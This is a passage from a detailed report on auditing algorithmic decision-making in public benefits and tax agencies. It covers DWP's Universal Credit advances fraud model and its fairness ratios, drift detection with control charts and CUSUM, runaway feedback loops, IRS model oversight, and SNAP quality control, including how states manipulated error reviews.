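Here r is the referral ratio, c is the correct-referral ratio and h is now the comparison group's hit rate. For people aged 55 to 65, the formula gives 2.9 if h is 10% and 4.0 if h is 50%. The result is never below 2.8, so if staff decisions are a fair guide to which referrals were wrong, these claimants bear more wrong referrals than those aged 35 to 44.

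Non-UK nationals have almost the same hit rate as UK nationals, and the difference is not statistically significant. The outcome test would therefore show no sign that the model treats non-UK nationals more harshly. But they face 2.3 times as many wrong referrals as UK nationals, which can happen even if the model uses the same threshold for everyone.

The department defends such differences on the grounds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. If a gang invents young applicants, the model would become more likely to flag real young applicants too. This explanation is plausible for claimants aged 16 to 24, whose referrals are also more likely to be correct. It is much less convincing for those aged 55 to 65, because a large number of fake older applicants should make that group's referrals more likely to be correct as well.

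The department calls a group's outcome "good" if its ratios for referral rate and hit rate are both above 1 or both below 1. Claimants aged 45 and over fail this test, and the department concedes that the model is not working as well for them as it expected. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1.

But the model refers couples nearly as often as single people and is right about them only a quarter as often. If the hit rate for single people is above about 21%, couples face more wrong referrals even though the model refers them less often. Claimants who reported an illness also pass, with a correct-referral ratio of 0.55, although the department treats a ratio of 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65 as a problem. The department has a better defence for the illness group, because the model refers so few of them that wrong referrals are also rare. Even so, a group can pass a test based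 only on direction when the model works badly for that group.

### How much fraud the model catches

The department left the scale of the model's use out of the transparency record under a freedom of information exemption for crime prevention. But the model referred requests from people aged 66 and over at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. Since it cannot have referred more than 100% of the older group's requests, it referred at most about 2% of the younger group's. The department warns against reading much into the ratio, because the older group made up only 0.1% of the requests analysed and had unusual claims, with most people eligible only through a younger partner or a move from an older benefit. The 2% limit holds however small the older group was.

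The other ratios then give a maximum of 3.4% for people aged 16 to 24 and 5.7% for those aged 55 to 65. Since people aged 35 to 44 were the largest group, the overall referral rate must have been below 4%.

This also limits how much fraud the model can have caught. The share of fraud a model catches is the share of requests it flags multiplied by the ratio of its hit rate to the overall fraud rate. In the running caseload, the model flags 10% of claims and its hit rate is 6.25 times the overall problem rate, so it catches about 62% of problems. The advances model can have caught at most 4% × 2.9, or just under 12%. The limit is similar if the department compared high-risk requests only with low-risk ones. By this calculation, the model rated at least 88% of the requests that staff would have refused on review as low-risk, though other controls may have stopped some of them.

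The actual share may be much lower. Schofield told the committee that over three years the model had identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, or roughly 2,300 a year. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. If its hit rate is 10%, it refers about 23,000 requests a year and catches about 7% of the fraud. If its hit rate is 30%, it refers about 7,800 and catches about 2%.

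A hit rate much above 30% seems unlikely. It would mean that over 10% of requests were fraudulent, or more than 100,000 a year. At the average advance of about £570, those requests would be worth roughly £60 million, the top of the department's estimated range for fraud and error in advances. These calculations are rough because they combine figures from different sources and periods, but the department could make them exact by publishing a few counts.

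### Refusals, missed cases and unmeasured traits

Every hit rate in the assessment depends on staff decisions, because a referral counts as "correct" if it ended in refusal, whether or not anyone later proved fraud. The department notes that people can make another request after a refusal. When someone made several, its analysts kept one at random, so an honest claimant who was refused at first and paid later could still count as a correct referral.

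Staff who cannot see the model's rating can still treat groups differently, because they see other details of the claim. Suppose that 30% of the UK nationals whom the model refers have made fraudulent requests, but only 20% of the non-UK nationals. If staff judge every UK national correctly but wrongly refuse about 11% of the honest non-UK nationals, the recorded hit rates will be 30% and 29%. That would produce the published ratio of 0.97 and make the model appear equally accurate for both groups. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures cannot rule it out. A second review of a random sample of refusals could show whether it did.

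The assessment gives no miss rates for any group. The random low-risk requests are meant to reveal missed fraud, but the assessment does not break their results down by age or nationality. Its tables therefore can't show whether people aged 35 to 44 have a low referral rate because they commit less fraud or because the model is bad at recognising the fraud they commit.

Age is the only characteristic in the tables that the department counts as legally protected. Universal Credit claimants can answer voluntary questions about other traits, but fewer than 70% of those whose requests the model rated high-risk had given a usable answer. The department does not analyse a trait when the share is below 70%. This sensibly guards against misleading results, but it leaves disability, sex, religion and ethnicity untested. The department also could not examine combinations of protected traits.

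The department says that nationality is not a protected characteristic either, but the Equality Act 2010 defines race as including nationality. The result for non-UK nationals therefore deserves as much attention as the results for age. A national statistics office could supply totals for each group, as one did for the Dutch student grants, so Amnesty International goes too far when it suggests, in evidence quoted by Trendall, that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

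### The case for keeping the model

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality, and then to repeat the analysis. Its main arguments were:

- Doing nothing about fraud is not an option, and checking everyone's evidence before payment would slow down every honest claimant.
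- A person always makes the decision, and a refusal does not automatically end the claim for Universal Credit itself.
- The model is about three times as effective as random selection.
- When staff approve a high-risk request, the median delay is one day.

The argument about delay is fairly strong for the typical claimant, but a median does not show how long the longest waits were. It also leaves out honest people whom staff wrongly refused. Even a day can matter to someone who asks for an advance because they cannot pay for food or rent.

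The model's benefits are harder to establish. The department says the model helped cut estimated advances fraud by more than half. Schofield put its direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, or at most about £700 for each rejected request. He argued that improvements to the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. The department estimated advances fraud at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap and reflect all the department's controls, so they provide little evidence of the model's own effect. The model may deter fraud, but measuring that would require a comparison with places or periods in which fraudsters knew it was switched off.

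It is also unclear whether the model has saved more than it cost; Trendall reports that the department did not answer when asked. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. She also objected to the rules on transparency records. The department left 17 fields of its record blank, citing the exemption for crime prevention, and no complaints body can review that decision, as one could if the department had refused a freedom of information request.

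The Public Law Project had pressed for this information for years. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the charity used a freedom of information request to obtain an earlier internal analysis, which found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The Public Law Project complained that the department would not explain how it would decide whether a system was free of discrimination. The 2025 assessment partly addresses this complaint by setting out a test, though a weak one.

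Shortly before the 2025 assessment appeared, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch called on the department to stop using any model with unexplained disparities, based on earlier internal documents. The published ratios support its concern about the burden on older claimants and non-UK nationals, although they do not prove that the model applies a lower threshold to either group. Pausing the model would apparently cost less than £2 million a year in direct savings. Unless the model has a large deterrent effect, a pause is therefore easier to justify than it would be for a tool that stopped most fraud.

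### Later assurances and tests

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the department had given assurances, including during a site visit, that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens covered by the withdrawal agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

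That conclusion rests partly on classified material, so outsiders cannot test it. Removing nationality from a model also does not guarantee equal referral rates, because other details of a claim can be related to nationality. The published ratio of 2.27 shows that the model referred non-UK nationals more often in 2024–25. EU citizens may have fared better than other non-UK nationals, but the assessment puts them all in one group.

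Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has since published DWP's 10 July letter about that assessment, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the department how many claims its models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, said the department did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to staff who decide whether to pay.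 But the department had already published ratios by age for that model and could have given him the counts behind them.

The department is now testing AI on a larger task, identifying existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026). These Targeted Case Reviews check whether people are receiving the right amount, and they can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

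A wrong referral could be more burdensome here than a one-day delay to an advance. Big Brother Watch describes a claimant who said the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". It expects the department to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. The department could include randomly chosen claims in the trial from the start, record each claim's chance of selection, and publish the number of reviews and errors in each group. It should count underpayments separately, because a model trained only to find overpayments could miss people the department owes money.

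## Detecting change over time

An audit covers the decisions an agency made during a set period, so its results can go out of date. DWP's ratios, for example, may change when the department retrains its advances model. Drift is a change over time in the error rate of the model, the staff or the two together. To detect it, auditors have to keep sampling, and they need a rule for telling a real change from ordinary variation between samples.

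### A control chart

Suppose an agency's normal error rate is 5% and its reviewers decide 200 randomly drawn cases a month. They will find ten errors in an average month, but seven or 14 would be unremarkable. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories, plots each month's rate against limits three standard deviations from the normal rate:

upper limit = p + 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

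With an error rate (p) of 5% and a monthly sample (n) of 200 cases, the upper limit is about 9.6%, so 20 or more errors in a month would raise an alarm. If the true rate stays at 5%, a false alarm will occur in about one month in 375, or once every 31 years.

The drawback of so few false alarms is slow detection. If the true rate rises to 8%, reviewers find 16 errors in an average month, and the count reaches 20 in only about 18% of months, so the average wait for an alarm is 5.6 months. By then, an agency that decides 20,000 cases a year would have made about 280 more wrong decisions than usual.

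With smaller samples, auditors wait much longer to detect a rise in the error rate. If they spread a yearly sample of 600 over 12 months, the upper limit for each month's 50 cases is 14.2%. When the true error rate is 8%, the sample exceeds that limit in about one month in 23. To catch the rise in about half of all months, auditors would need to sample around 475 cases a month, more than a quarter of the running caseload.

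These limits assume a simple random sample. Auditors who sample flagged and unflagged cases at different rates should plot the weighted error rate and calculate the limits from its standard error.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A control chart treats each month separately, so several slightly bad months in a row may never raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess errors. E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the usual formula:

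Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here Uᵢ is the running total after month i, Xᵢ is the number of errors that month and μ₀ is the normal number. K is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up, and a common choice is half the increase that auditors want to detect. For a rise from ten errors to 16, K is 3. Each month the auditors therefore add the number of errors and subtract 13, but never let the total fall below zero. Suppose they raise an alarm when it reaches 9:

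| Month | Errors in 200 cases | Error rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5% | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 8.5% | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 7.0% | 7 |
| 5 | 18 | 9.0% | 12 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in month 5, although no month crossed the control chart's limit of 9.6%.

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, defines as the average number of samples before an alarm. A good chart has a long run length when nothing has changed and a short one when something has:

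| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 375 months | About 490 months |
| 8% | 5.6 months | About 3.6 months |

The CUSUM is therefore faster and gives fewer false alarms, but its settings have to suit the office. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) simulated hospital monitoring in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, and they warn that the number of cases and the normal failure rate both affect the results. A limit of 9 that works for 200 cases a month would be far too high for an office that reviews 40.

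Hospitals can run such charts cheaply because they already record many outcomes. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, for example, applied the method to past records of newborns with low Apgar scores, which are ratings of a baby's condition shortly after birth. A benefits agency, however, has to pay a reviewer for every point on the chart.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

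If an agency runs an ordinary significance test on each month's cases at the usual 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test keeps the total risk at 5% however often auditors check the results.

In one simple version, the auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.6 (8% divided by 5%) for each wrong decision and by about 0.97 (92% divided by 95%) for each correct one. If the true error rate is 5% or lower, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A month with 16 errors in 200 cases multiplies the number by about 5. Two such months in a row would bring it to about 25, and the auditors could conclude that the true error rate was above 5%.

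This test is slow to detect a rise in errors that follows a long normal period. A normal month with ten errors cuts the number to about a quarter of its previous value. After a normal year, an error rate of 8% would typically have to last 13 months before the number reached 20. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its total cannot fall below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. A sequential test therefore suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new version of the model has made decisions worse, while a CUSUM suits permanent monitoring.

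### Four causes of a changed error rate

An alarm shows that the measured error rate has probably changed, but not why. There are four main explanations, and auditors need a different record or sample to check each one:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases are coming in | More self-employed parents claim | Error rates for each type of claim |
| The model no longer fits, or has broken | The benefit rules change, or a data feed fails | Recommendations compared with reference decisions, and logged inputs compared with the original records |
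| Staff rely on the model more or less | A backlog leaves less time for checks | The decision log and the error detection rate |
| Reviewers have changed their standard | A new reviewer is stricter | A fixed set of old cases that reviewers decide again |

A change in the mix of cases can raise the overall error rate even if staff decide every type of claim as accurately as before. Suppose staff get 3% of employees' claims wrong and 13% of self-employed parents' claims. If self-employed parents' share of claims rises from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 8%. Auditors can check for this by applying the new error rates to the old mix of cases. Here the result is still 5%, so the change in mix explains the whole increase. The agency is still making more mistakes, and may need to train staff to handle self-employed claims.

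Staff can also cause the error rate to rise. Suppose the model's recommendations are wrong in 10% of cases, staff overturn 60% of those, and they introduce errors of their own in 1% of cases. The final error rate is 5%. If staff become less attentive and overturn only 30% of the wrong recommendations, the rate rises to 8%, although the model is no worse.

These changes can also cancel out. If the model's error rate rose from 10% to 20% while the share of its errors that staff corrected rose from 50% to 75%, the final error rate would stay at 5%, assuming staff introduced no new errors. The agency would depend much more on its staff without knowing it. Auditors should therefore chart the model's error rate and the final error rate separately.

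If the model has become less accurate, auditors can rerun the same version on the logged inputs. A different score suggests a software fault. If the score is the same, they should compare the inputs with the original records, because a model can work as designed on wrong data, as Allegheny County's did when it received zeros. If the inputs are correct too, the model probably no longer fits the cases.

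A hold-out provides another check. If errors rise equally there, the model is unlikely to be the cause.

### Reviewing old cases again

Auditors should check early whether the reviewers' standard has changed, because a stricter standard can look like a worse model or less careful staff. Every six months or so, they can put the same set of finished cases back into the ordinary queue, after removing the earlier answers and any signs of the cases' age. They should tell reviewers which version of the rules to apply. Because the cases haven't changed, a lasting shift in the answers must come from the reviewers.

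Suppose reviewers faulted ten of 200 old cases the first time and now fault 16. This exactly matches a rise from 5% to 8%, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers might have changed eight answers from "correct" to "wrong" and two from "wrong" to "correct". If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

A set with many borderline cases is a stronger test of whether reviewers' standards have changed, because reviewers seldom change their minds about obvious cases. But it exaggerates how much a new standard would affect the ordinary caseload. Reviewers may also start to recognise the cases, so auditors should replace some each round and keep enough of the old ones to compare rounds.

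### Monitoring inputs and scores automatically

An agency can monitor a model's inputs and scores without reviewing any cases. In the running caseload, the model flags about 38 of the 385 claims that arrive in a typical week. If a fault doubled that number, an automatic check would detect the change within days, while a monthly sample might not detect it for months. Counting zeros and blanks in the inputs can also expose a broken data feed.

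More elaborate methods compare the whole pattern of incoming data with that of an earlier period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews the use of such methods in medicine, including a study that ran a CUSUM on a statistic measuring how much sets of COVID-19 audio data differed.

These methods cannot show whether decisions have become worse. A flu outbreak could triple the number of long claims and change the scores sharply, while staff decide each claim as accurately as before. Conversely, if the government lowered the age limit for sick children, many claims might look the same as last year's and receive the same scores, although some would now break the rules. Only someone who knew the new rule and checked the claims would find the errors.

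The two approaches work well together. An agency can sample the same number of cases every month and draw an extra random sample whenever an automatic check finds something unusual.

### When a model learns from its own selections

Retraining on newer cases is the usual remedy for a model that no longer fits, but it can worsen the fit if the model selected those cases itself.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, demonstrated this with a simple mathematical model. One police officer visits one of two areas each day:

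1. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, representing crimes that police have recorded there.
2. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the officer would discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Splitting visits in proportion to crime would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of visits instead approaches 100%. More visits produce more recorded crimes, which lead to more visits. If the two areas have equal crime rates, their shares settle at levels that depend on chance and the old records, so the split never comes to reflect the equal rates.

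The researchers also simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of police visits, but in the simulation police eventually went only there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Their solution is to discard some discovered crimes, in proportion to how often police visit the area. If police spend 90% of their days in A, the program discards 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, the shares then moved towards the correct ones. The method is related to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which also corrects for unequal chances of selection. It also worked on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions remained noisy.

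Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and they acknowledge that their solution may fail if this assumption is wrong. The solution also needs every area to have some chance of a visit, so it would not work for the unflagged claims in the running caseload, which staff never investigate.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, studied what happens to people whom a model never selects. They simulated a lender that learns whether people repay only if it approves their loans. Its first training data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The lender then retrained its model over 12 periods. The table uses a measure of accuracy called AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one:

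| Simulated lender | Share of the group approved | AUC in the lender's own data | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 0% | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Retraining, with 1% of refused applicants approved at random | 14.6% | 0.783 | 0.738 |
| No missing borrowers at the start | 58.6% | 0.779 | 0.777 |

Retraining alone never corrected the mistake. The worst model looked best in the lender's own data because that data didn't include the people the model was wrong about.

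Random approvals helped, but slowly. If one refused applicant in 100 belongs to the group and the lender approves 1% of refusals at random, it will approve a member of the group about once in every 10,000 refusals, and it would need many more examples before the model changed. Chien and colleagues also point out that a random loan can harm someone who cannot repay it.

In the running caseload, the agency could add each year's 300 random investigations of unflagged claims to the training data, with a weight of 60 each. The agency has to keep sampling because new kinds of mistake can appear at any time. Suppose one appears in 0.5% of unflagged claims, or 90 a year. The sample would include one or two of them on average, but in about 22% of years it would include none. The agency should also keep some random cases out of the training data so that it can test the new model on them.

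### The US Treasury inspector's 2025 report

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* reports that the IRS has kept its main selection formula, known as DIF, out of this loop by fitting it only to random research audits. This has a drawback, because adding non-random data improved predictions in the paper's simulations.

Some newer IRS models do not learn from audit results. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examines models for individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships. It explains that the model for individuals estimates what each line of a tax return should contain, based on the relationships between lines. The model gives the highest risk scores to the largest differences from these estimates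 and sends the examiner the three most suspicious issues. It replaced manual screening, in which different employees had reached different conclusions about the same returns.

The IRS trains this model on each year's new returns, which helps the model keep up with changes in how people file. But because the model searches for unusual entries, it may miss a mistake that many taxpayers make. Audit results could reveal such mistakes.

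TIGTA found that the IRS was not using those results enough. It suggested checking which of the model's recommended issues led to a change in tax, and which productive issues examiners had added themselves. The model could then stop recommending issues that consistently led to no change and start recommending those it had missed.

TIGTA also found that the IRS could not readily show whether its models improved on earlier methods. The IRS had tested the models before introducing them, in some cases with random samples and comparison groups, but had no adequate process for checking them afterwards. For the corporate model, it had no specific data on audit results. TIGTA recommended a plan to measure performance and correct drift, and cited GAO's advice that agencies should decide in advance how much drift is acceptable. An agency could do this with a control chart that has written limits.

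Slow audits make such monitoring harder. The corporate audits that the IRS closed in the 2023 fiscal year had taken more than a year on average. The IRS began auditing 2021 individual returns in October 2022 and ran the model on them for the last time in February 2023, so almost no audit results were available in time to improve that year's model.

TIGTA's advice would give the IRS useful information, but it could create a feedback loop. If the model stops recommending an issue, examiners will probably check it less often, and the IRS may not notice if the problem later becomes common. Examiners can add issues themselves, which gives some protection, but only on returns the IRS has already chosen to audit. None of TIGTA's three recommendations calls for random audits of the other returns. However, the IRS was following earlier advice from GAO by reviewing a sample of partnership returns that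 its model had rated as having no risk.

The IRS agreed with all three recommendations but said that carrying out two of them, including the one on drift, would depend on staffing and new Treasury guidance. An undated list of TIGTA recommendations shows all three as open. IRS officials later told GAO that staff cuts would mean fewer audits, which could leave the agency without enough results to retrain its models when new tax laws change how people behave.

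## Rules, incentives and what happens after a finding

An audit or a control chart can show that errors have risen, but someone then has to decide whether to switch the model off and whom to repay. An agency should settle these questions before it draws the first sample of cases, because afterwards its managers will know which answers cost the least.

### What to decide before the first draw

In the running caseload, staff confirmed a problem in 600 claims. Suppose they refused all 600, and reviewers now examine a random 120 of these refusals and conclude that 12 were wrong. That is 10%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 17%. The agency should already have written down how many wrong refusals it will tolerate, and what it will do if the sample doesn't settle the question. With a limit of 3%, its rule might be:

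| 95% range for wrong refusals | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 3% | Carry on and publish the result | Head of the benefit |
| Includes 3% | Draw more cases within a month | Audit team |
| Entirely above 3% | Suspend the model and search for other wrong refusals | A named official outside the benefit's management |

Without the middle row, the agency could protect its model by keeping the sample small. If reviewers found two wrong refusals among 20, the rate would again be 10%, but the range would run from about 1% to 32%, so the result would not be enough to suspend the model.

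The official responsible for suspending the model needs the authority to do so and a fallback, such as selecting claims to check at random. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

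The agency should publish its limit before the draw. Afterwards it should publish the sampling method, the counts, the number of unfinished reviews and what it did about the result.

### Wrong decisions outside the sample

If 12 of 120 sampled refusals were wrong, the best estimate for all 600 is 60. Repaying only the 12 people in the sample would leave about 48 others without their money. EDPS raises this objection to sampling in general, because errors in unselected cases may go unnoticed, leaving the people affected with no immediate route to redress.

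The sample can help the agency find wrong refusals outside it if the errors share a cause. Suppose nine of the 12 wrong refusals in the sample happened because an employer's records arrived late, and late records affected 90 of the 600 claims. Nine errors in the sample correspond to about 45 in the caseload, so the agency could reopen all 90 claims and expect to overturn half. After also correcting the other three errors in the sample, it would have corrected about 48 of the 60 wrong refusals in the caseload.

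The remaining 12 would be among some 400 unreviewed refusals. Finding them would take about 34 reviews for each one found, which is a modest amount of work if a refusal cost a family a month's income. A larger agency might have to settle for writing to everyone affected and extending the deadline for appeals, although many people won't reply.

Repayment should cover any penalties or debts that followed from the wrong decision. The agency also needs to correct its records, or it will train the next model on the wrong refusals.

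### What the rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and must "monitor the operation" of the system. Developers must design it so that those people can stay alert to relying too much on its output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

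US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, it requires testing before deployment, "periodic human review" where feasible, training for operators and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless the agency grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind state governments, which run many benefit programmes.

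Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to monitor results to "safeguard against unintentional outcomes". For high-risk systems, according to Green, it also requires human intervention during the process and a final decision by a human.

In the UK, the legal safeguards for automated decisions depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, advises organisations to analyse how often their reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why.

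None of these rules requires an agency to draw a random sample of cases. An agency could monitor processing times, complaints and overrides, and still learn nothing about the cases its model never flagged. The rules for US food assistance don't refer to AI, but they have required random sampling for decades.

### Random quality control in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income households buy food. States decide which households qualify and how much each receives, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises the states. The sampling rules are in eCFR's *Performance Reporting System*, part of the federal regulations.

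Each month a state draws one sample from a list of households that received benefits and another from a list of decisions to deny, suspend or end them. Every case on the two lists must have an equal or known chance of selection. A large state reviews at least 1,020 cases a year from the first list and 680 from the second, and cannot replace a selected case with another. Reviewers must not have taken part in the decision or discussed it with the staff who did.

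For a household receiving benefits, the reviewer interviews a member and checks the facts with outside sources such as employers and banks. For a denial, the reviewer mainly checks whether the file supports the state's reason. Both types of review exclude households under investigation for deliberate violations, so the results omit some of the most disputed cases.

USDA then reviews part of the state's first sample again and adjusts the state's figures:

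adjusted average = F + b × (S − s)

Here F is the average overpayment that federal reviewers find in the smaller sample, s is the average the state found in the same cases, and S is the state's average in its full sample. The slope b is how much the federal finding tends to rise for each extra dollar the state finds. Suppose the state found an average overpayment of $12 in its full sample and $10 in the smaller one, where federal reviewers found $15. If b is 1.2, the adjusted average is $17.40. With an average benefit of $200, the overpayment rate is 8.7%, compared with the 6% the state reported. USDA makes the same adjustment for underpayments and adds the two rates to get the payment error rate.

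States must also correct each error they find. They reimburse underpaid households and recover overpayments, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. A random review can therefore leave a family with a debt. A household that refuses to cooperate with a reviewer can lose its benefits.

In the 2023 fiscal year, states reviewed 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households. Correcting the reviewed cases therefore fixes almost none of the errors, and the programme relies on corrective action plans for the rest. A state needs a plan if its payment error rate reaches 6% or it completes less than 98% of its required reviews. The plan must identify each problem's cause and geographic extent, set a date for fixing it, and explain how the state will check that the fix worked.

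### How states biased their reviews

For years USDA paid bonuses to the states with the lowest or most improved error rates, and it could fine states with high ones. Several states hired the same consultant, Julie Osnes, to lower their rates.

Virginia's social services department admitted that the consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct. If they could not, the department told them to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers objected that this was biased, and a manager pressured them to comply. They said this included threats of dismissal and bad performance reports. The department received undeserved bonuses for three years and agreed to pay back $7.15 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*.

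Wisconsin's methods were more varied. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* lists the practices the state admitted, which included:

- discouraging people from answering requests for information, so that reviewers could drop their cases
- asking leading questions to get answers that removed an error
- giving extra scrutiny only to cases in which a reviewer had found an error
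- leaving relevant information out of the documents that USDA would see.

The extra scrutiny could remove findings of error but not add them. Leaving out information undermined the federal check because USDA's reviewers work mainly from the state's own records.

Dropping cases can greatly lower a state's measured error rate. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases with an average benefit of $200 and finds $16,000 of errors, or 8% of the $200,000 paid. If it drops 50 cases that contain half of the errors, the remaining 950 cases have $8,000 of errors in about $190,000 of benefits, or 4.2%. The regulations penalize unfinished reviews by adding twice the standard error, multiplied by the unfinished share, to the error rate. With 5% unfinished and a standard error of one percentage point, that adds only 0.1 points. Federal auditors also estimate errors for incomplete cases, which should reduce the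 advantage of dropping them, but they cannot know what a full review would have found.

The Department of Justice described a later agreement with Louisiana as its fifth with a state agency over such manipulation. Florida then agreed to pay $17.5 million (Florida Trend, *State to pay $17.5 million for improper reporting of SNAP benefits*). The consultant and her company settled for $751,571 (Department of Justice, *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*). Mississippi alone had paid her $463,000, according to the Northside Sun.

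States now need USDA's approval to hire a contractor for quality control. They must also give USDA 24 hours' notice before discussing a sampled case with the contractor, so that the agency can join. These rules make it harder to repeat the scheme with a consultant, but a state's own managers can still pressure reviewers.

### The 2025 cost-sharing law

The incentive to report a low error rate is about to become much stronger. Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, states will pay a share from October 2027, and the share depends on their measured error rate:

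| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Lieb (2026) reports in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* that nine states had rates low enough to pay nothing at first. States at 13.33% or above get a temporary exemption, so a state at 13% could briefly save money by making more mistakes.

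The samples are too small for such narrow bands. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, put the typical standard error at 1.1 percentage points. A state with a true error rate of 7%, in the middle of its band, would therefore be placed in the wrong band more than a third of the time. On 2023 figures, chance alone could have determined whether California paid nothing or over $2 billion.

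USDA's older penalties, still in force, allow for this uncertainty. A state is liable only if there is a 95% probability that its rate exceeded 105% of the national rate, for at least the second year in a row. The new law uses the estimate alone. USDA would need nearly five times as many reviews to cut the chance of a wrong band to 5% for that state at 7%. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that current reviews cost about $100 million a year. A gradual scale would cost less than adding reviews, since a small error in the estimate would cause only a small error in the bill.

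In *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, Rachidi (2026) defends the law and argues that the debate has overlooked low-income households, whom improper payments affect most. This is a fair point because underpaid households go short of food and overpaid ones may have to repay money they have already spent.

The payment error rate leaves out people whom the state wrongly refuses. The U.S. Code defines the rate using a sample of "participating households", which excludes anyone who was refused benefits. Suppose 1,000 households with hard-to-verify income apply, and 900 of them are eligible. Approving them all would create 100 payment errors, while refusing them all would create none and leave the 900 eligible households without benefits.

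USDA measures wrong denials using a second sample, but it reports them in a separate error rate that does not affect a state's share of the costs. Neither sample includes people who give up before applying.

It is too early to say how far states have responded by turning eligible people away. Corinth (2026), in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing*, reports that the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. But the same law also expanded work requirements and restricted eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers, so the fall alone is weak evidence of wrongful refusals.

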